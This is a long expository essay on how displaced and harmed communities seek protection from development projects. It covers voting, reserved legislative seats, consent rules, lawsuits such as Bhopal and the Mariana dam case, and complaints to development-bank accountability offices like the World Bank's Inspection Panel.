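Sen's critics have mostly looked for counterexamples. Olivier Rubin (2009) pointed to the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people died of hunger under elected governments. Defenders can reply that the death tolls were small by historical standards, which is reasonable, although estimates for Bihar vary widely. They can also reply that Malawi and Niger were not functioning democracies, but this risks making Sen's claim true by definition if they judge whether a democracy functions by whether it prevents famine.

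A more modest version of Sen's claim fits the historical record better than his absolute rule. Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer (2009) argued that any government, even a democratic one, may find it politically rational to do nothing when a famine affects few people. They found that famines kill fewer people in democracies than in autocracies, and that this advantage grows with the share of the population affected. This implies that elections protect people least when the victims are a small minority.

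Elections also do much less about ordinary hunger. Sen himself made this point with Jean Drèze in 1989. They calculated that India's normal death rate was so much higher than China's that the extra deaths exceeded the toll of China's famine every eight years or so. A famine is sudden and easy to photograph, and voters can tell whom to blame for it, while the death of a child from diarrhea after years of poor nutrition rarely makes the news.

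### When the majority gains from the harm

Suppose a province of 930,000 voters is deciding whether to build a dam. It would save 900,000 of them $100 each and cost the other 30,000, who live in the valley, $5,000 each. The dam would do $150 million of harm and $90 million of good, so it fails a cost-benefit test. It would still win a referendum by 30 to 1, because each vote counts the same however much the voter stands to lose.

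People in the valley can do better in a general election than in a referendum on the dam. Most people will not choose a party because of $100, but someone who is about to lose a farm may. If the two main parties are within 2% of each other, 30,000 people who vote on this one issue can decide the result, so both parties have a reason to offer them better land. Neither has much reason to if one party always wins by 20%. The valley's votes therefore have the most influence when the election is close and nobody else has strong views about the dam, and the least when the majority badly wants the water or dislikes the people in the valley. India was a democracy when it built most of its large dams, so having a vote does not always stop a dam.

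Ireland in the 1840s shows that a minority can have representatives and still lose. It elected over 100 of the roughly 650 members of the British House of Commons, although few Irish people could vote for them. About a million people died in the potato famine while Parliament argued over how much relief British taxpayers should fund. Britain was not a democracy by modern standards, so the famine is not a counterexample to Sen. But even if every Irish adult could have voted, Irish members would have been outnumbered.

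Other people have no vote. Foreign residents can get one. Swedish municipalities spent more on education and social services after immigrants gained the right to vote in local elections in 1975, according to research that Falch and colleagues cite. Extending the vote to people in another country is much harder, since few electorates would let residents of a country downstream help choose their government. Children depend on adults to vote with them in mind, as American mothers apparently did. People not yet born cannot vote, so a few governments have created offices to represent them.

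### Reserved seats

A state can help a minority that would otherwise be outvoted by guaranteeing it seats in the legislature. India's constitution does this for the Scheduled Tribes and for the Scheduled Castes, the groups once treated as untouchable. Everyone in a reserved constituency can vote, but only members of the group it is reserved for can stand for election.

Rohini Pande (2003) used the timing of changes in reserved legislative seats to measure their effects on policy in 16 Indian states between 1960 and 1992. Each group's share of seats is based on its share of the population, but officials update it only after a new census. Because the population changes gradually while the number of seats changes in jumps, a policy shift just after a jump is probably a response to the seats. Pande found that states with more seats for the Scheduled Tribes spent a larger share of their budgets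 on tribal welfare programs, and states with more seats for the Scheduled Castes reserved more government jobs for disadvantaged groups.

These gains are real, but a program aimed at a group may do little for most of its members. Francesca Jensenius (2015) compared reserved constituencies with similar unreserved ones and found that three decades of reservation for the Scheduled Castes had made no detectable difference to local development or to the gap between them and everyone else. One likely reason is that Scheduled Castes are a minority in almost every constituency reserved for them. Their representatives need other groups' votes and a party's nomination, so they have good reason not to press their own group's interests very hard. The two studies are compatible because Pande measured state governments' decisions, while Jensenius measured outcomes in individual constituencies.

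The evidence is stronger for women in village councils. Indian states reserve a third of council leaderships for women, and West Bengal and Rajasthan chose the villages effectively at random. Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo (2004) found that councils led by women invested more in what women in those villages had asked for, above all drinking water. In Brazil, deaths among children under five fell after municipalities elected a female mayor (Hessel, González Jaramillo and colleagues, 2020, *Increases In Women's Political Representation Associated With Reductions In Child Mortality*). But voters chose these mayors, so the towns that elected women may also have been changing in other ways that helped children.

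Women make up about half of a village, and men benefit from clean water too. A small minority that wants to stop something the majority values is in a much worse position. Scheduled Tribes held reserved seats roughly in proportion to their 8% of the population throughout the decades when India built most of its dams. Legislators with 8% of the seats can trade their support for a welfare program that costs everyone else very little, but they can't offer much that would persuade the other 92% to give up a reservoir.

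## Giving affected people a right to refuse or to sue

A legal right can protect people who would lose any vote on a reservoir, provided the majority cannot override it. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) describes two main forms of such a right. Under a *property rule*, nobody can take a farmer's land unless he agrees to the price. Under a *liability rule*, someone can take or destroy the land without his agreement but must pay a price that a court or agency sets.

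The same house can come under both rules. A neighbor who wants it has to persuade the owner to sell, while a government that wants to build a road through it can usually force a sale. Accidents nearly always come under the liability rule, because a factory can't negotiate in advance with everyone its chemicals might injure.

### What can go wrong with a price or a veto

Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town that wants to turn 1,000 privately owned parcels of land into a park. The town has 100,000 residents who would each pay $100 for it, so the park is worth $10 million to them. The market price of a parcel is $8,000, and 999 owners value their land at exactly that. The last owner, Taney, is attached to his and wouldn't sell for less than $12,000. The park is worth building because the land is worth less to its owners, $8,004,000 in total, than the park is to the residents.

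If the town can force everyone to sell at the market price, it gets the park for $8 million and Taney loses $4,000. He cannot prove that the land is worth more to him, since anyone hoping for more money would say the same.

A veto protects Taney but may stop the park from being built. The town could pay him $12,500 and everyone else $8,500, and all of them would gain. But each owner knows the town needs his signature. If the owners hold out for an average of $10,500, the total comes to $10.5 million and the town gives up. Offering everyone a premium wouldn't work either, because paying $12,000 for every parcel would cost $12 million.

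If only one owner feels as Taney does, forcing the sale does little harm in total. If more than 500 did, the park would do more harm than good, but a town that paid the market price wouldn't notice and would build it anyway. Displaced people may often feel as Taney does. Many resettled families in Gujarat, for example, would have swapped their new farms for their old ones.

### Consent on paper

International standards give indigenous peoples something close to a property rule, called *free, prior and informed consent*. They must be able to decide on a project without pressure, before officials approve it, and knowing what it will do to them. The UN's 2007 Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which is not binding, rules out relocating them without this consent. For other projects on their land, it says governments have to consult them "in order to obtain" consent, and people disagree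 about whether a refusal is final. The main binding treaty, the International Labour Organization's Convention 169, covers about two dozen countries and lets a government move people who refuse if it follows a set legal procedure.

Neither text protects farmers who aren't indigenous. India's 2013 land acquisition law gives other landowners a say too. Before the state takes land for a private company, 80% of the affected landowning families must agree, or 70% for a public-private partnership, so one holdout can't block a project. The law also raised rural compensation to between two and four times the market price, partly because buyers and sellers often understate prices to avoid tax.

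The exceptions cover many of the projects that displace people. The government does not need the families' consent for its own projects, which include most large dams, although in officially designated tribal areas it is supposed to get the consent of the village assembly. Thirteen older laws, including those on railways, highways and coal, have their own procedures. In December 2014 a new government issued an order that exempted several more kinds of project, including industrial corridors. It let the order lapse the next year after protests, but several states have since passed similar exemptions.

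Tenants and farm laborers count as affected families under the law and can receive some benefits, but they have no say in whether the project goes ahead. In a village with 50 landowning families and 50 landless ones, the consent of 40 landowning families meets the 80% requirement even if the other 60 families object.

### The Niyamgiri votes

Villagers in the Niyamgiri hills of Odisha, in eastern India, stopped a mine. Vedanta, a mining company then listed in London, had built an alumina refinery below the hills and expected to supply it with bauxite mined at the top. The Dongria Kondh, a tribe of about 8,000 people, regard the hills as sacred. India's environment ministry refused permission for the mine in 2010, and Vedanta's partner, a state-owned mining company, challenged the refusal in court.

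In April 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that village assemblies should consider whether the mine would violate their religious and forest rights. The hills had more than 100 villages, but the state government picked only 12 to vote. A judge observed each meeting, and all 12 villages rejected the mine. The ministry turned the mine down in January 2014, and in 2016 the Supreme Court refused to reopen the matter.

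The Dongria Kondh had help that few villages get. Campaigners had publicized their case abroad for years, and the Church of England and Norway's state pension fund had sold their shares in Vedanta. A 2006 law recognized forest dwellers' rights even where they had no land titles. The ministry in Delhi had already opposed the mine, so it's hard to say whether the villagers' votes would have stopped a mine the ministry wanted.

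Vedanta still needed as much bauxite after the refusal, and it kept the refinery running on ore from elsewhere. In 2023 it won the rights to a deposit at Sijimali, in the same state, where villagers say somebody forged the resolutions recording their consent.

### Who consents for a village

A company that can choose whether to seek consent from a chief, a council or an assembly of all adults will probably choose whichever is most likely to agree. Even an honest chief may not represent the people who stand to lose most. At the Kariba dam, the household heads who kept their families' compensation would presumably have been the ones to consent.

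Consent can also be fake. In 2013, officials relied on a resolution with 1,125 signatures in favor of the Mahan coal mine in Madhya Pradesh. Villagers and Greenpeace said that only 184 people had attended the meeting and that some of the signatures were in the names of dead people.

But a company may be able to get signatures for a bad deal without forging them. Suppose it needs signatures from 80 of 100 families, each of which values its land at $10,000. It offers $9,000 to every family that signs, and once it has 80 signatures the state will take the remaining land for $7,000. The families would do best if they all refused. But a family that expects 80 others to sign is better off signing, because it will get $9,000 instead of $7,000. Even a false rumor that most families have signed may therefore lead them all to sign, and the company can then report unanimous consent to a deal that cost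 each family $1,000. A secret ballot would prevent this if every family got the same price however it voted.

Calabresi and Melamed's third kind of rule, *inalienability*, forbids a sale even when the owner is willing. Several states in India use it to stop outsiders from buying tribal land. It protects owners whom a buyer might trick or frighten, but it also hurts those who want to sell, because fewer people can bid.

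### Suing after the harm

People who had no chance to refuse can only seek money afterward. The table shows how long this took in some prominent cases.

| Case | Harm | Outcome | Delay | What claimants received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal gas leak, India | 1984 | $470 million settlement in 1989 | 8 years until payments began | 25,000 rupees for most injured people, later doubled |
| Coal plant in Gujarat, India (*Jam v. IFC*) | From about 2012 | Courts dismissed the case; last appeal failed in 2022 | 7 years in court | Nothing |
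| Mariana dam collapse, Brazil (London case) | 2015 | Company liable in 2025; no sum set | 11 years so far | Nothing yet from the court |
| Grand Coulee Dam, US: Colville tribes | About 1940 | Settlement in 1994 | Over 50 years | $53 million, plus at least $15 million a year |
| Grand Coulee Dam, US: Spokane Tribe | About 1940 | Act of Congress in 2019 | Nearly 80 years | Yearly payments, at first a quarter of the Colville tribes' |
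| Garrison Dam, US: Three Affiliated Tribes | 1953 | Act of Congress in 1992 | Nearly 40 years | Interest on a $149.2 million fund |

Gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in their homes. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company. Few victims could afford a lawyer, so India's parliament gave the government the sole right to sue on their behalf. The government first sued in New York for more than $3 billion, but a judge sent the case back to India. The government then settled without consulting the victims.

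When India's Supreme Court approved the settlement, it assumed about 3,000 deaths and 100,000 injuries. Officials eventually made awards to about 574,000 people, so the average came to about $800 each instead of about $4,600. The judges defended the settlement as a way to get relief to victims quickly, and a full trial might well have taken another decade. But in 2004 more than $300 million was still in the fund. The government later sought more money from the company, and the Supreme Court refused the request in 2023.

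### A lender that nobody could sue

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for lending to companies, lent $450 million for a coal plant on the coast of Gujarat. In 2015, fishermen and farmers sued the IFC in Washington, where it has its headquarters, blaming the plant for ruining their catch and their water. Two courts dismissed the case because they considered international organizations almost completely immune from lawsuits.

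In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court held by seven votes to one that international organizations have only the immunity that foreign governments have, which does not cover commercial activities. Campaigners expected the ruling to open development lenders to lawsuits from around the world.

However, the exception for commercial activities applies only when a lawsuit is based on conduct in the United States. The fishermen argued that IFC staff in Washington had failed to supervise the loan properly. The lower courts ruled that the case was based on how a plant in India operated, and dismissed it again. Since development banks lend mostly for projects abroad, the same reasoning would defeat many similar claims.

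### The London case over the Mariana dam

The Fundão dam, near the city of Mariana in Brazil, held waste from an iron mine. When it collapsed in November 2015, the waste killed 19 people and flowed more than 600 kilometers down the Doce River to the sea. The mine's operator, Samarco, belonged to the Brazilian company Vale and a subsidiary of the Anglo-Australian company BHP. Brazilians could sue BHP in England because one of its two parent companies was listed in London at the time.

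The claimants filed their case against BHP in 2018. According to the Court of Appeal's *Municipio de Mariana & Ors v BHP Group (UK) Ltd & Anor* (2026), a judge struck it out in 2020 and appeal judges restored it in 2022. In November 2025 the High Court found BHP liable under Brazilian law, and in May 2026 the Court of Appeal refused to let the company appeal.

No court has yet decided what anyone will receive. A second trial will use 40 lead claimants to work out which losses count, according to Serle Court's *Permission to appeal refused in landmark Brazilian dam litigation*. BHP's *UK Group Action* says this trial will run from April 2027 to March 2028. Each claimant must then prove their own losses in a third phase, which has no date.

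The claim is for £36 billion, as de Paoli and Trivedi (2026) report in *Private Credit Investors Clash Over £36 Billion BHP Dam Collapse Litigation*. This is about £60,000 for each of the 600,000 original claimants, though they include towns and businesses that may have lost far more than a family. By early 2026 the two sides had together spent over £300 million, or about £500 per claimant. A fisherman suing alone could never have paid for such a case, but investors were willing to fund it because so many people sued together.

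Many claimants have meanwhile taken money in Brazil. The main compensation program there paid R$11.6 billion to 316,800 people between February 2025 and September 2026, according to BHP's *New Rio Doce Agreement transfers over R$ 1.2 billion in new payments* (2026). The average was about R$36,600, very roughly $7,000. Fully documented claims took about 20 days. But applicants had to drop their other lawsuits, including the London one, according to the claimants' law firm (Agência Brasil, 2025). IOM3 (2025), a professional body for mining and materials, reported that 64% of the people in the London case were not eligible for the Brazilian deal.

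BHP expects the number of active claimants to fall from about 620,000 to 340,000, because the English court has upheld the releases people signed in Brazil. The company cites the releases as evidence that compensation in Brazil works. Some people may have signed because they thought the offer was fair, but others may have signed because they could not wait.

Suppose two families each have a 70% chance of winning R$100,000 in London in four years, and lawyers and funders will keep 30% of any award. On average, each family can expect R$49,000. For a family that can borrow at 5% a year, that is worth about R$40,000 today, so it should turn down an immediate offer of R$35,000. For a family in debt at 15%, it is worth only about R$28,000, so it should take the offer. The poorer family therefore settles for less, even though both have the same legal right and the same chance of winning.

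Some towns have also given in and accepted the Brazilian deal. In March 2025, 31 of the 46 eligible municipalities were refusing it. In August 2026, nine months after the High Court found BHP liable, Mariana and 18 other municipalities joined it, according to DZRH News' *Mariana, 18 more Brazil cities join Vale-BHP dam collapse compensation deal* (2026).

Since September 2026, the claimants' side has also been fighting internally over who controls the case. A committee representing the claimants tried to replace their law firm, PGMBM, with a rival run by former PGMBM staff. The High Court ruled in October that only individual clients could dismiss their lawyers. Parreiras (2026) reports in *Disputa de advogados de atingidos deixa conta milionária em Londres* that the court also ordered committee members to pay £300,000 within 14 days. Rose (2026) reports in *Fight for control of Mariana Dam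 litigation heads to Court of Appeal* that the Court of Appeal has agreed to hear the committee's appeal.

A different investment fund is backing each side. One of them, North Wall Capital, had already doubled its money in 2023, when the other refinanced its loans to the law firm. The funders haven't necessarily done anything wrong, since they took a large risk on a case that a judge had once thrown out. But a funder may want to settle earlier or hold out longer than the claimants would, and hundreds of thousands of people in Brazil can't easily tell whose advice serves them.

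### Tribes that waited decades

Grand Coulee Dam, in Washington State, flooded land belonging to the Colville and Spokane tribes and destroyed their salmon fishing. The government originally paid the Colville tribes about $63,000 for their land and the Spokane about $4,700. In 1946 Congress created a commission to hear old tribal claims, which had to be filed by 1951. The Colville tribes had a claim on file that they could later expand to cover the dam's electricity revenue. The Spokane had filed no claim over the dam, so they had to persuade Congress to pay them voluntarily.

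The two tribes lost land to the same dam and had much the same grievance, so a missed deadline probably explains most of the 25-year gap between their settlements. The Spokane also got no lump sum for the years they had waited.

Garrison Dam, in North Dakota, flooded about 150,000 acres of the Fort Berthold reservation. The Three Affiliated Tribes had asked for about $22 million in compensation and received $12.6 million. The fund Congress created for them in 1992 was roughly equal to the $9.4 million difference plus 40 years of interest at about 7%. Congress had therefore tried to correct for the delay, but many of the people who lost their farms had died by then.

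### Laws that make companies look for harm

Many people harmed by a company's subsidiary or supplier cannot sue the company itself. France tried to change this in 2017 with its duty-of-vigilance law. Large companies must publish and carry out a plan to identify and prevent serious harm to people and the environment, including harm by their foreign subsidiaries. The law covers companies with more than 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, according to L&E Global's *France* (2026).

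Campaign groups and unions can sue to enforce the law, and they have started to win. In June 2025 an appeal court upheld a ruling that the postal company La Poste's plan was inadequate. A Paris court ordered TotalEnergies to revise its plan so that it covers the emissions from customers' use of its oil and gas, in a case that campaign groups and the city of Paris filed in 2020. Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026) reports that the company has six months to do so and has appealed.

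Victims have received much less. A French court awarded the first damages in March 2026, nine years after the law passed, in a case against the cosmetics group Yves Rocher, whose Turkish subsidiary had dismissed 132 union members in 2018. Only six of the 81 former employees who sued won damages, and Clifford Chance's *French court awards first-ever damages under the French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026) describes the compensation as very limited. According to World March of Women (2026), most of the others lost their claims because they had signed a settlement with the subsidiary in 2019. As in Brazil, people who accepted early payments gave up the right to seek more. The ruling was open to appeal when issued.

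The European Union adopted a similar law in 2024, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, but weakened it before any company had to comply. It originally covered EU companies with over 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. Amendments in 2026 raised these thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion (Clifford Chance, *Omnibus I*, 2026). The change exempts about 70% of the companies originally covered, leaving 2,907, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The remaining companies are the largest, so the share of harmful activity no longer covered is probably well below 70%.

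The loss of a common right to sue may matter more. The 2024 version gave victims a right to damages across the EU, but the amended one leaves liability to each country's law. Some of those laws may be inadequate. A law firm's analysis found that Luxembourg's existing legislation could not guarantee civil liability, according to woxx's *Il faut assurer l'effectivité de la directive* (2026).

Regulators will still be able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*. For a company just above the threshold, the maximum fine is €45 million. A fine may deter some harm, but the money doesn't go to the victims. Countries have until July 2028 to pass the necessary laws, and companies must comply from July 2029.

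### What people without money need in order to use a right

A right to refuse is much easier to use than a right to compensation. The Niyamgiri villagers had to attend a meeting and vote, while the London claimants have needed eight years and a team of barristers. But refusal works only if the company has to wait for the answer and someone independent checks the vote. Vedanta built its refinery before it had permission to mine, which gave the state government a reason to keep trying to overturn the refusal.

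When victims sue, someone else has to pay their lawyers in advance, which usually means combining many claims. The victims then need a way to control whoever acts for them. At Bhopal they had none, because the government had taken over their claims by law. In the London case each client can dismiss the lawyers, but one client out of 400,000 doing so makes no difference. Claimants would have more control if a committee could replace the lawyers after a secret ballot of the claimants, though rival funders might try to influence the vote.

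Claimants also need money to live on while they wait. Courts could require a company that has lost on liability to make interim payments, which would count toward the final award and would not require claimants to drop their claims. This would remove much of the pressure on poor families to settle early. It would also weaken the company's incentive to delay. At DuPont, delay made polluting cheaper than preventing pollution. Interim payments would be unfair to a company that later won on appeal, so courts would have to keep them modest or wait until the main appeals were over.

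None of this helps if no court will hear the case. The fishermen in Gujarat had free lawyers and won in the US Supreme Court, but the lower courts then dismissed their case because the plant was in India.

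## Giving affected people somewhere to complain

In 2011, before they sued the IFC, the fishermen in Gujarat complained to an office that the IFC keeps for people harmed by its loans. The office found that the IFC had not properly checked how the plant would affect the fishermen. The IFC's managers disputed many of the findings, and the office could not overrule them.

An *accountability mechanism* is an office, usually inside a development bank, that hears complaints from people harmed by the bank's projects. People can complain for free and without a lawyer, regardless of which country's courts would take the case. The first of these offices, the World Bank's Inspection Panel, grew out of a fight over the Sardar Sarovar dam.

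### How Sardar Sarovar led to the Inspection Panel

In 1979 a tribunal settled how four Indian states would share the Narmada River and fixed the height of a dam on it. Officials then expected the reservoir to displace a little over 6,000 families. Thayer Scudder, a World Bank consultant, visited in 1983 and warned that the states had no adequate resettlement plan, but the Bank approved $450 million for the dam and its canals in 1985. By 1992 the official estimate was about 40,000 families. Population growth of 2% a year would have raised 6,000 families to only about 7,800. Some of the remaining increase came from counting adult sons as separate families, but the early surveys had also been poor.

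Local groups at first pressed for better terms. In 1987, under pressure from them and the Bank, Gujarat widened its five-acre offer, which helps explain why many resettled families there later did fairly well. Maharashtra and Madhya Pradesh, where most of the displaced people lived, did not match the offer. Activists led by Medha Patkar formed the Narmada Bachao Andolan (Save the Narmada Movement) and began to oppose the dam outright.

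Patkar's movement could not hurt the Bank directly, so it and its foreign allies lobbied the rich governments that the Bank depends on for money. Patkar testified before a US congressional subcommittee in 1989, and Japan withdrew its funding for the turbines in 1990. That winter thousands of protesters marched toward the dam until police stopped them at Gujarat's border, where Patkar and several others fasted for about three weeks. In 1991 the Bank agreed to an independent review.

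Bradford Morse, a former head of the UN Development Programme, led the review with Thomas Berger, a former Canadian judge. They reported in June 1992 that at least 100,000 people lived in the 245 villages the reservoir would affect, and that the canals would affect about 140,000 farmers as well. The Bank had approved its loans without knowing who these people were. Maharashtra and Madhya Pradesh treated many tribal families as encroachers with no right to new land. India had not finished the environmental studies it had promised. Morse and Berger concluded that resettling everyone was impossible under the prevailing conditions, and they advised the Bank to "step back from the Projects and consider them afresh."

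The review did not consider the dry districts that would get the water, because the Bank had asked Morse only about resettlement and the environment. Supporters of the dam objected to this omission, but benefits to those districts don't refute the review's finding that the states could not resettle the people in the valley.

In October 1992 the Bank's Board, whose directors represent member governments, voted to continue if India met a list of conditions within six months. The United States, Japan and Germany were among the governments that voted against continuing. In March 1993, as the deadline arrived, India gave up the remaining $170 million of the loans instead of meeting the conditions.

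India could do this because a lender's leverage is smaller than the sum it withholds: the borrower loses only the extra cost of borrowing elsewhere. Suppose other lenders would have charged India five percentage points more each year for ten years. Replacing $170 million would then have cost it about $85 million extra, ignoring any repayments along the way. Giving five acres to each of 40,000 families would take about 80,000 hectares, which would cost $120 million at $1,500 a hectare. At these invented prices, a government that cared only about money would do without the lender. The Bank could have threatened its other loans to India, which were worth far more, but India was one of its biggest customers.

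India finished the dam with its own money. After the movement sued, the Supreme Court halted construction for several years in the 1990s. In 2000 it voted two to one to let work resume, on condition that resettlement kept pace with each increase in the dam's height. The prime minister inaugurated the dam in 2017. When the reservoir first filled to the top in 2019, activists said thousands of families were still waiting for proper resettlement.

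The campaign had a larger effect on the Bank than on the dam. Campaigners argued that people should not need years of international protest to get a hearing. *The World Bank as an Enforcer of Human Rights* (Graham and Zvobgo, 2018) describes how advocacy groups and donor governments together pushed the Bank to create a permanent complaints body. The US Congress mattered most, because it had to approve American money for the Bank's fund for the poorest countries. The Board created the complaints body, called the Inspection Panel, in September 1993.

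Scudder had given the Bank's staff much of the relevant information when he warned them ten years earlier. The Morse review added detail and also brought the facts to legislators and governments that could withhold money from the Bank. This suggests that information protects people mainly when it reaches someone who has leverage and a reason to use it.

### How a complaint moves through the Panel

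The Board appoints the Inspection Panel's three members for a single five-year term each. The Panel says it is independent of the Bank's managers and reports directly to the Board. It covers the Bank's loans to governments. The IFC, which lends to companies, has had a separate office, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), since 1999.

The table follows a complaint through the Panel under the rules that the Board adopted in 2020.

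| Stage | What happens | How the complaint can end |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Two or more affected people, or someone acting for them, describe the harm and say they have already raised it with the Bank | The Panel declines to register it, for example because the loan closed too long ago |
| Reply | The Bank's managers respond in writing | The complainants accept what the managers offer |
| Eligibility | The Panel checks the facts, usually with a visit, and recommends for or against an investigation | The Panel recommends against one |
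| Approval | The Board decides whether to allow the investigation | The Board refuses |
| Mediation | The complainants and the borrower can choose to negotiate first | They reach an agreement, and the Panel does not investigate |
| Investigation | The Panel examines whether the Bank broke its own policies and whether this caused the harm | The Panel finds no violation |
| Action plan | Managers propose what to do, and the Board decides whether to approve it | The Board accepts a weak plan, or the borrower gives up the loan |

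The Board's power to refuse investigations was a serious obstacle in the 1990s. Borrowing governments sit on the Board, and several times they and the Bank's managers prevented an investigation by producing an action plan at the last minute. The Board restricted this practice in 1999 and has since usually let investigations go ahead.

In March 2025 the Board made the mediation service a separate entity. The Panel still receives complaints, decides which are eligible and investigates them. Mediation lets complainants bargain for what they want, such as a road or a cash payment. But a village that settles quietly may get its road without anyone finding out whether the Bank broke its rules, so people near the next project may learn nothing from the case.

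The Panel judges the Bank, not the borrower. It cannot stop construction, award compensation or write the action plan, and Graham and Zvobgo note that it cannot force the Bank to bring a project into line with the Bank's own policies. So its findings have an effect only if someone else acts on them. After a complaint about a road project in Uganda, the government prosecuted road workers who had committed sexual assault and compensated their victims. The Bank also withheld new loans to Uganda starting in 2016, a much bigger threat than canceling one project and one the Panel could not have made.

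China's response to an investigation was closer to India's. In 2000 the Panel found apparent violations in a plan to move poor farmers within Qinghai province, onto land that Tibetans and other minorities regard as theirs. The Bank asked for long and expensive studies. China dropped that part of the project from the loan and said it would pay for the work itself, which put the project outside the Panel's authority.

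### How many complaints lead to a result

Many other development banks have copied the Panel. The largest study of what these complaint mechanisms achieve is Accountability Counsel's *Accountability in action or inaction?* (2025), which covers 2,270 complaints to 16 mechanisms through 2022. Its researchers looked for *commitments*, meaning explicit promises by a bank or its client to correct, repair or prevent a harm. They also conducted 45 interviews about 25 of the complaints. Accountability Counsel represents people who bring such complaints, so it knows the process well but has an interest in showing that complainants need more help and stronger rules.

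| | Led to any commitment | Had a commitment completed |
|---|---|---|
| All closed complaints | 15% | 10% |
| Eligible complaints | 46% | 31% |

These figures, from the study's summary, are approximate. Elsewhere the study gives the share of closed complaints with a commitment as 13% or 14%, and the share of eligible complaints with a completed one as 43%. Some of the differences may come from how the researchers counted merged complaints and from their exclusion of the European Investment Bank, which publishes little about outcomes. On any of these figures, most complaints produced no recorded commitment.

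The 10% figure probably understates how often complaining helps. It leaves out informal settlements, and the Panel closes about as many complaints outside its formal process as within it. Some complainants may also have been wrong about the harm or complained to the wrong bank. Over 80% of complaints that completed mediation or investigation produced at least one commitment, so the biggest obstacle is getting that far.

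But a completed commitment may do nothing for the person who complained. Of the 900 commitments that banks and their clients completed, 203 were changes to the banks' own policies, procedures, manuals and staff training. Only 35 were cash payments, 8 were grants of land and 5 were housing. A better manual may protect people near the next project, which some complainants said they wanted, but it does not compensate someone who has lost land. Mediation produced 50 of the 69 promises of cash, while investigations produced nearly all the promises to change how a bank works.

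### Who can complain successfully

People who have no leverage often don't know that a complaints office exists, and may have to write to it in a foreign language about policies they've never seen. Civil society groups can do this for them. Accountability Counsel confirmed such support in only 13.5% of closed complaints, but these made up 42% of the complaints that led to commitments. That means roughly 41% of complaints with confirmed support led to commitments, compared with 9% of the rest.

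Groups choose whom to help, so this gap does not show that their support makes a complaint more likely to succeed. Suppose that out of 100 complaints, 20 are strong and have a 40% chance of success, while the other 80 have a 5% chance. If groups back 13 of the strong complaints and their help has no effect, 40% of the supported complaints will succeed, compared with about 8% of the rest. Selection alone could therefore produce a gap almost as large as the observed one.

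In a study published in 2020, Graham and Zvobgo tried to separate the two explanations. They collected every Inspection Panel and CAO case up to spring 2017 and recorded whether the complainants won an acknowledgment of harm, a change to the project or compensation. Complaints with help from nongovernmental organizations were more likely to lead to compensation and project changes, but no more likely to lead to acknowledgments. Staff of these organizations confirmed in interviews that they screen cases. One Ukrainian group phones the people affected, asks for documents and then visits the site before it agrees to help.

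The researchers also checked whether supported complaints succeeded because they were better written. They were much more likely to contain the basic elements of a good complaint, but this explained only a small part of their advantage. Most of it came from screening or from help that doesn't show in the text, such as lobbying the Bank or going to the press. If lobbying matters a good deal, a process meant to judge complaints on their merits also responds to leverage.

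Although indigenous complainants often have little power at home, they were more likely than others to win acknowledgment and changes to projects. They were no more likely to get compensation. Graham and Zvobgo attribute their greater success to the Bank's special rules for projects that affect indigenous peoples, which are hard to follow, so there are more violations to find. Detailed rules can therefore help people who have no leverage, if someone checks compliance.

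Complaining can also be dangerous. In 21 of the 25 complaints (84%) that Accountability Counsel studied through interviews, people described retaliation, violence or threats. In Ecuador, a community leader fled the country after a death threat while the complaint was still open. A Moroccan complainant described a ten-year blacklist that kept people seen as troublemakers from getting jobs. The 25 complaints are not a representative sample. Most of the people interviewed had support from a civil society group, and the researchers avoided interviewing some people with the most traumatic experiences, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

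Even so, fear of retaliation is another reason why silence may not mean people are content. Banks can reduce the danger when they choose to. After the World Bank sent a strongly worded letter to its client at the Bujagali dam in Uganda, the intimidation stopped at once. The client wanted to keep the Bank's money, which gave the Bank a kind of leverage the villagers lacked.

### What happens after a promise

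The Inspection Panel has one of the best reported records of getting promises kept. Banks and their clients completed 69% of the commitments that came from its cases, compared with 50% at the CAO and 13% at the African Development Bank's mechanism (where the status of nearly half is unknown). But in most World Bank cases, the only evidence of completion is a report from the Bank's own managers. Since 2020 the Panel has been able to verify some action plans, but only when the Board approves.

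At Olkaria in Kenya, where the Bank helped pay for a geothermal power project, the Panel confirmed that the resettlement of Maasai families was deficient. Managers later reported that every action in their plan was complete, including building five more houses. Residents told Accountability Counsel that 14 families had needed houses and that the new ones were inadequate. They also said that the power company had paid people 40,000 shillings each to say that it had kept its promises. No independent party has determined which account is right, which is the problem with letting managers assess their own work.

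Support from outside groups seems to make less difference at this stage. Accountability Counsel found that supported complaints led to an average of about eight commitments, compared with five for other complaints, but the shares completed were similar (53% and 48%). A group that is good at getting a complaint accepted may not have the money or staff to monitor a construction site for years.

Independent monitoring doesn't help much once the lender has left. At the Reventazón dam in Costa Rica, the CAO found the IFC's response unsatisfactory, then closed the case because the IFC no longer had an investment in the company. After people in Pakistan complained about how officials had taken land, the Asian Development Bank canceled the loan, which left the bank with no leverage over the officials. Early exits came up in 6 of the 25 complaints with interviews.

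Complainants sometimes want the lender to withdraw. Nepalese villagers and campaigners brought the Panel's first case, against the Arun III dam, and the Bank's president withdrew from the project in 1995. But an Indian state company later took it over and began construction in 2018. A lender has the most leverage before it leaves, since afterward the borrower has nothing more to lose. Accountability Counsel recommends that banks set money aside for repairs and write penalties for early exit into their contracts. This would preserve some leverage, although a borrower with other sources of finance might refuse to sign.

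### Whether complaints change later projects

A complaint can protect people who never made one if it makes the lender more careful. Graham and Zvobgo cite research by Mark Buntaine (2015) that found complaints had changed the World Bank's lending patterns. This is encouraging if the Bank turns down projects that would have done great harm, but less so if those projects are then funded by another lender with no complaints office, as Arun III was.

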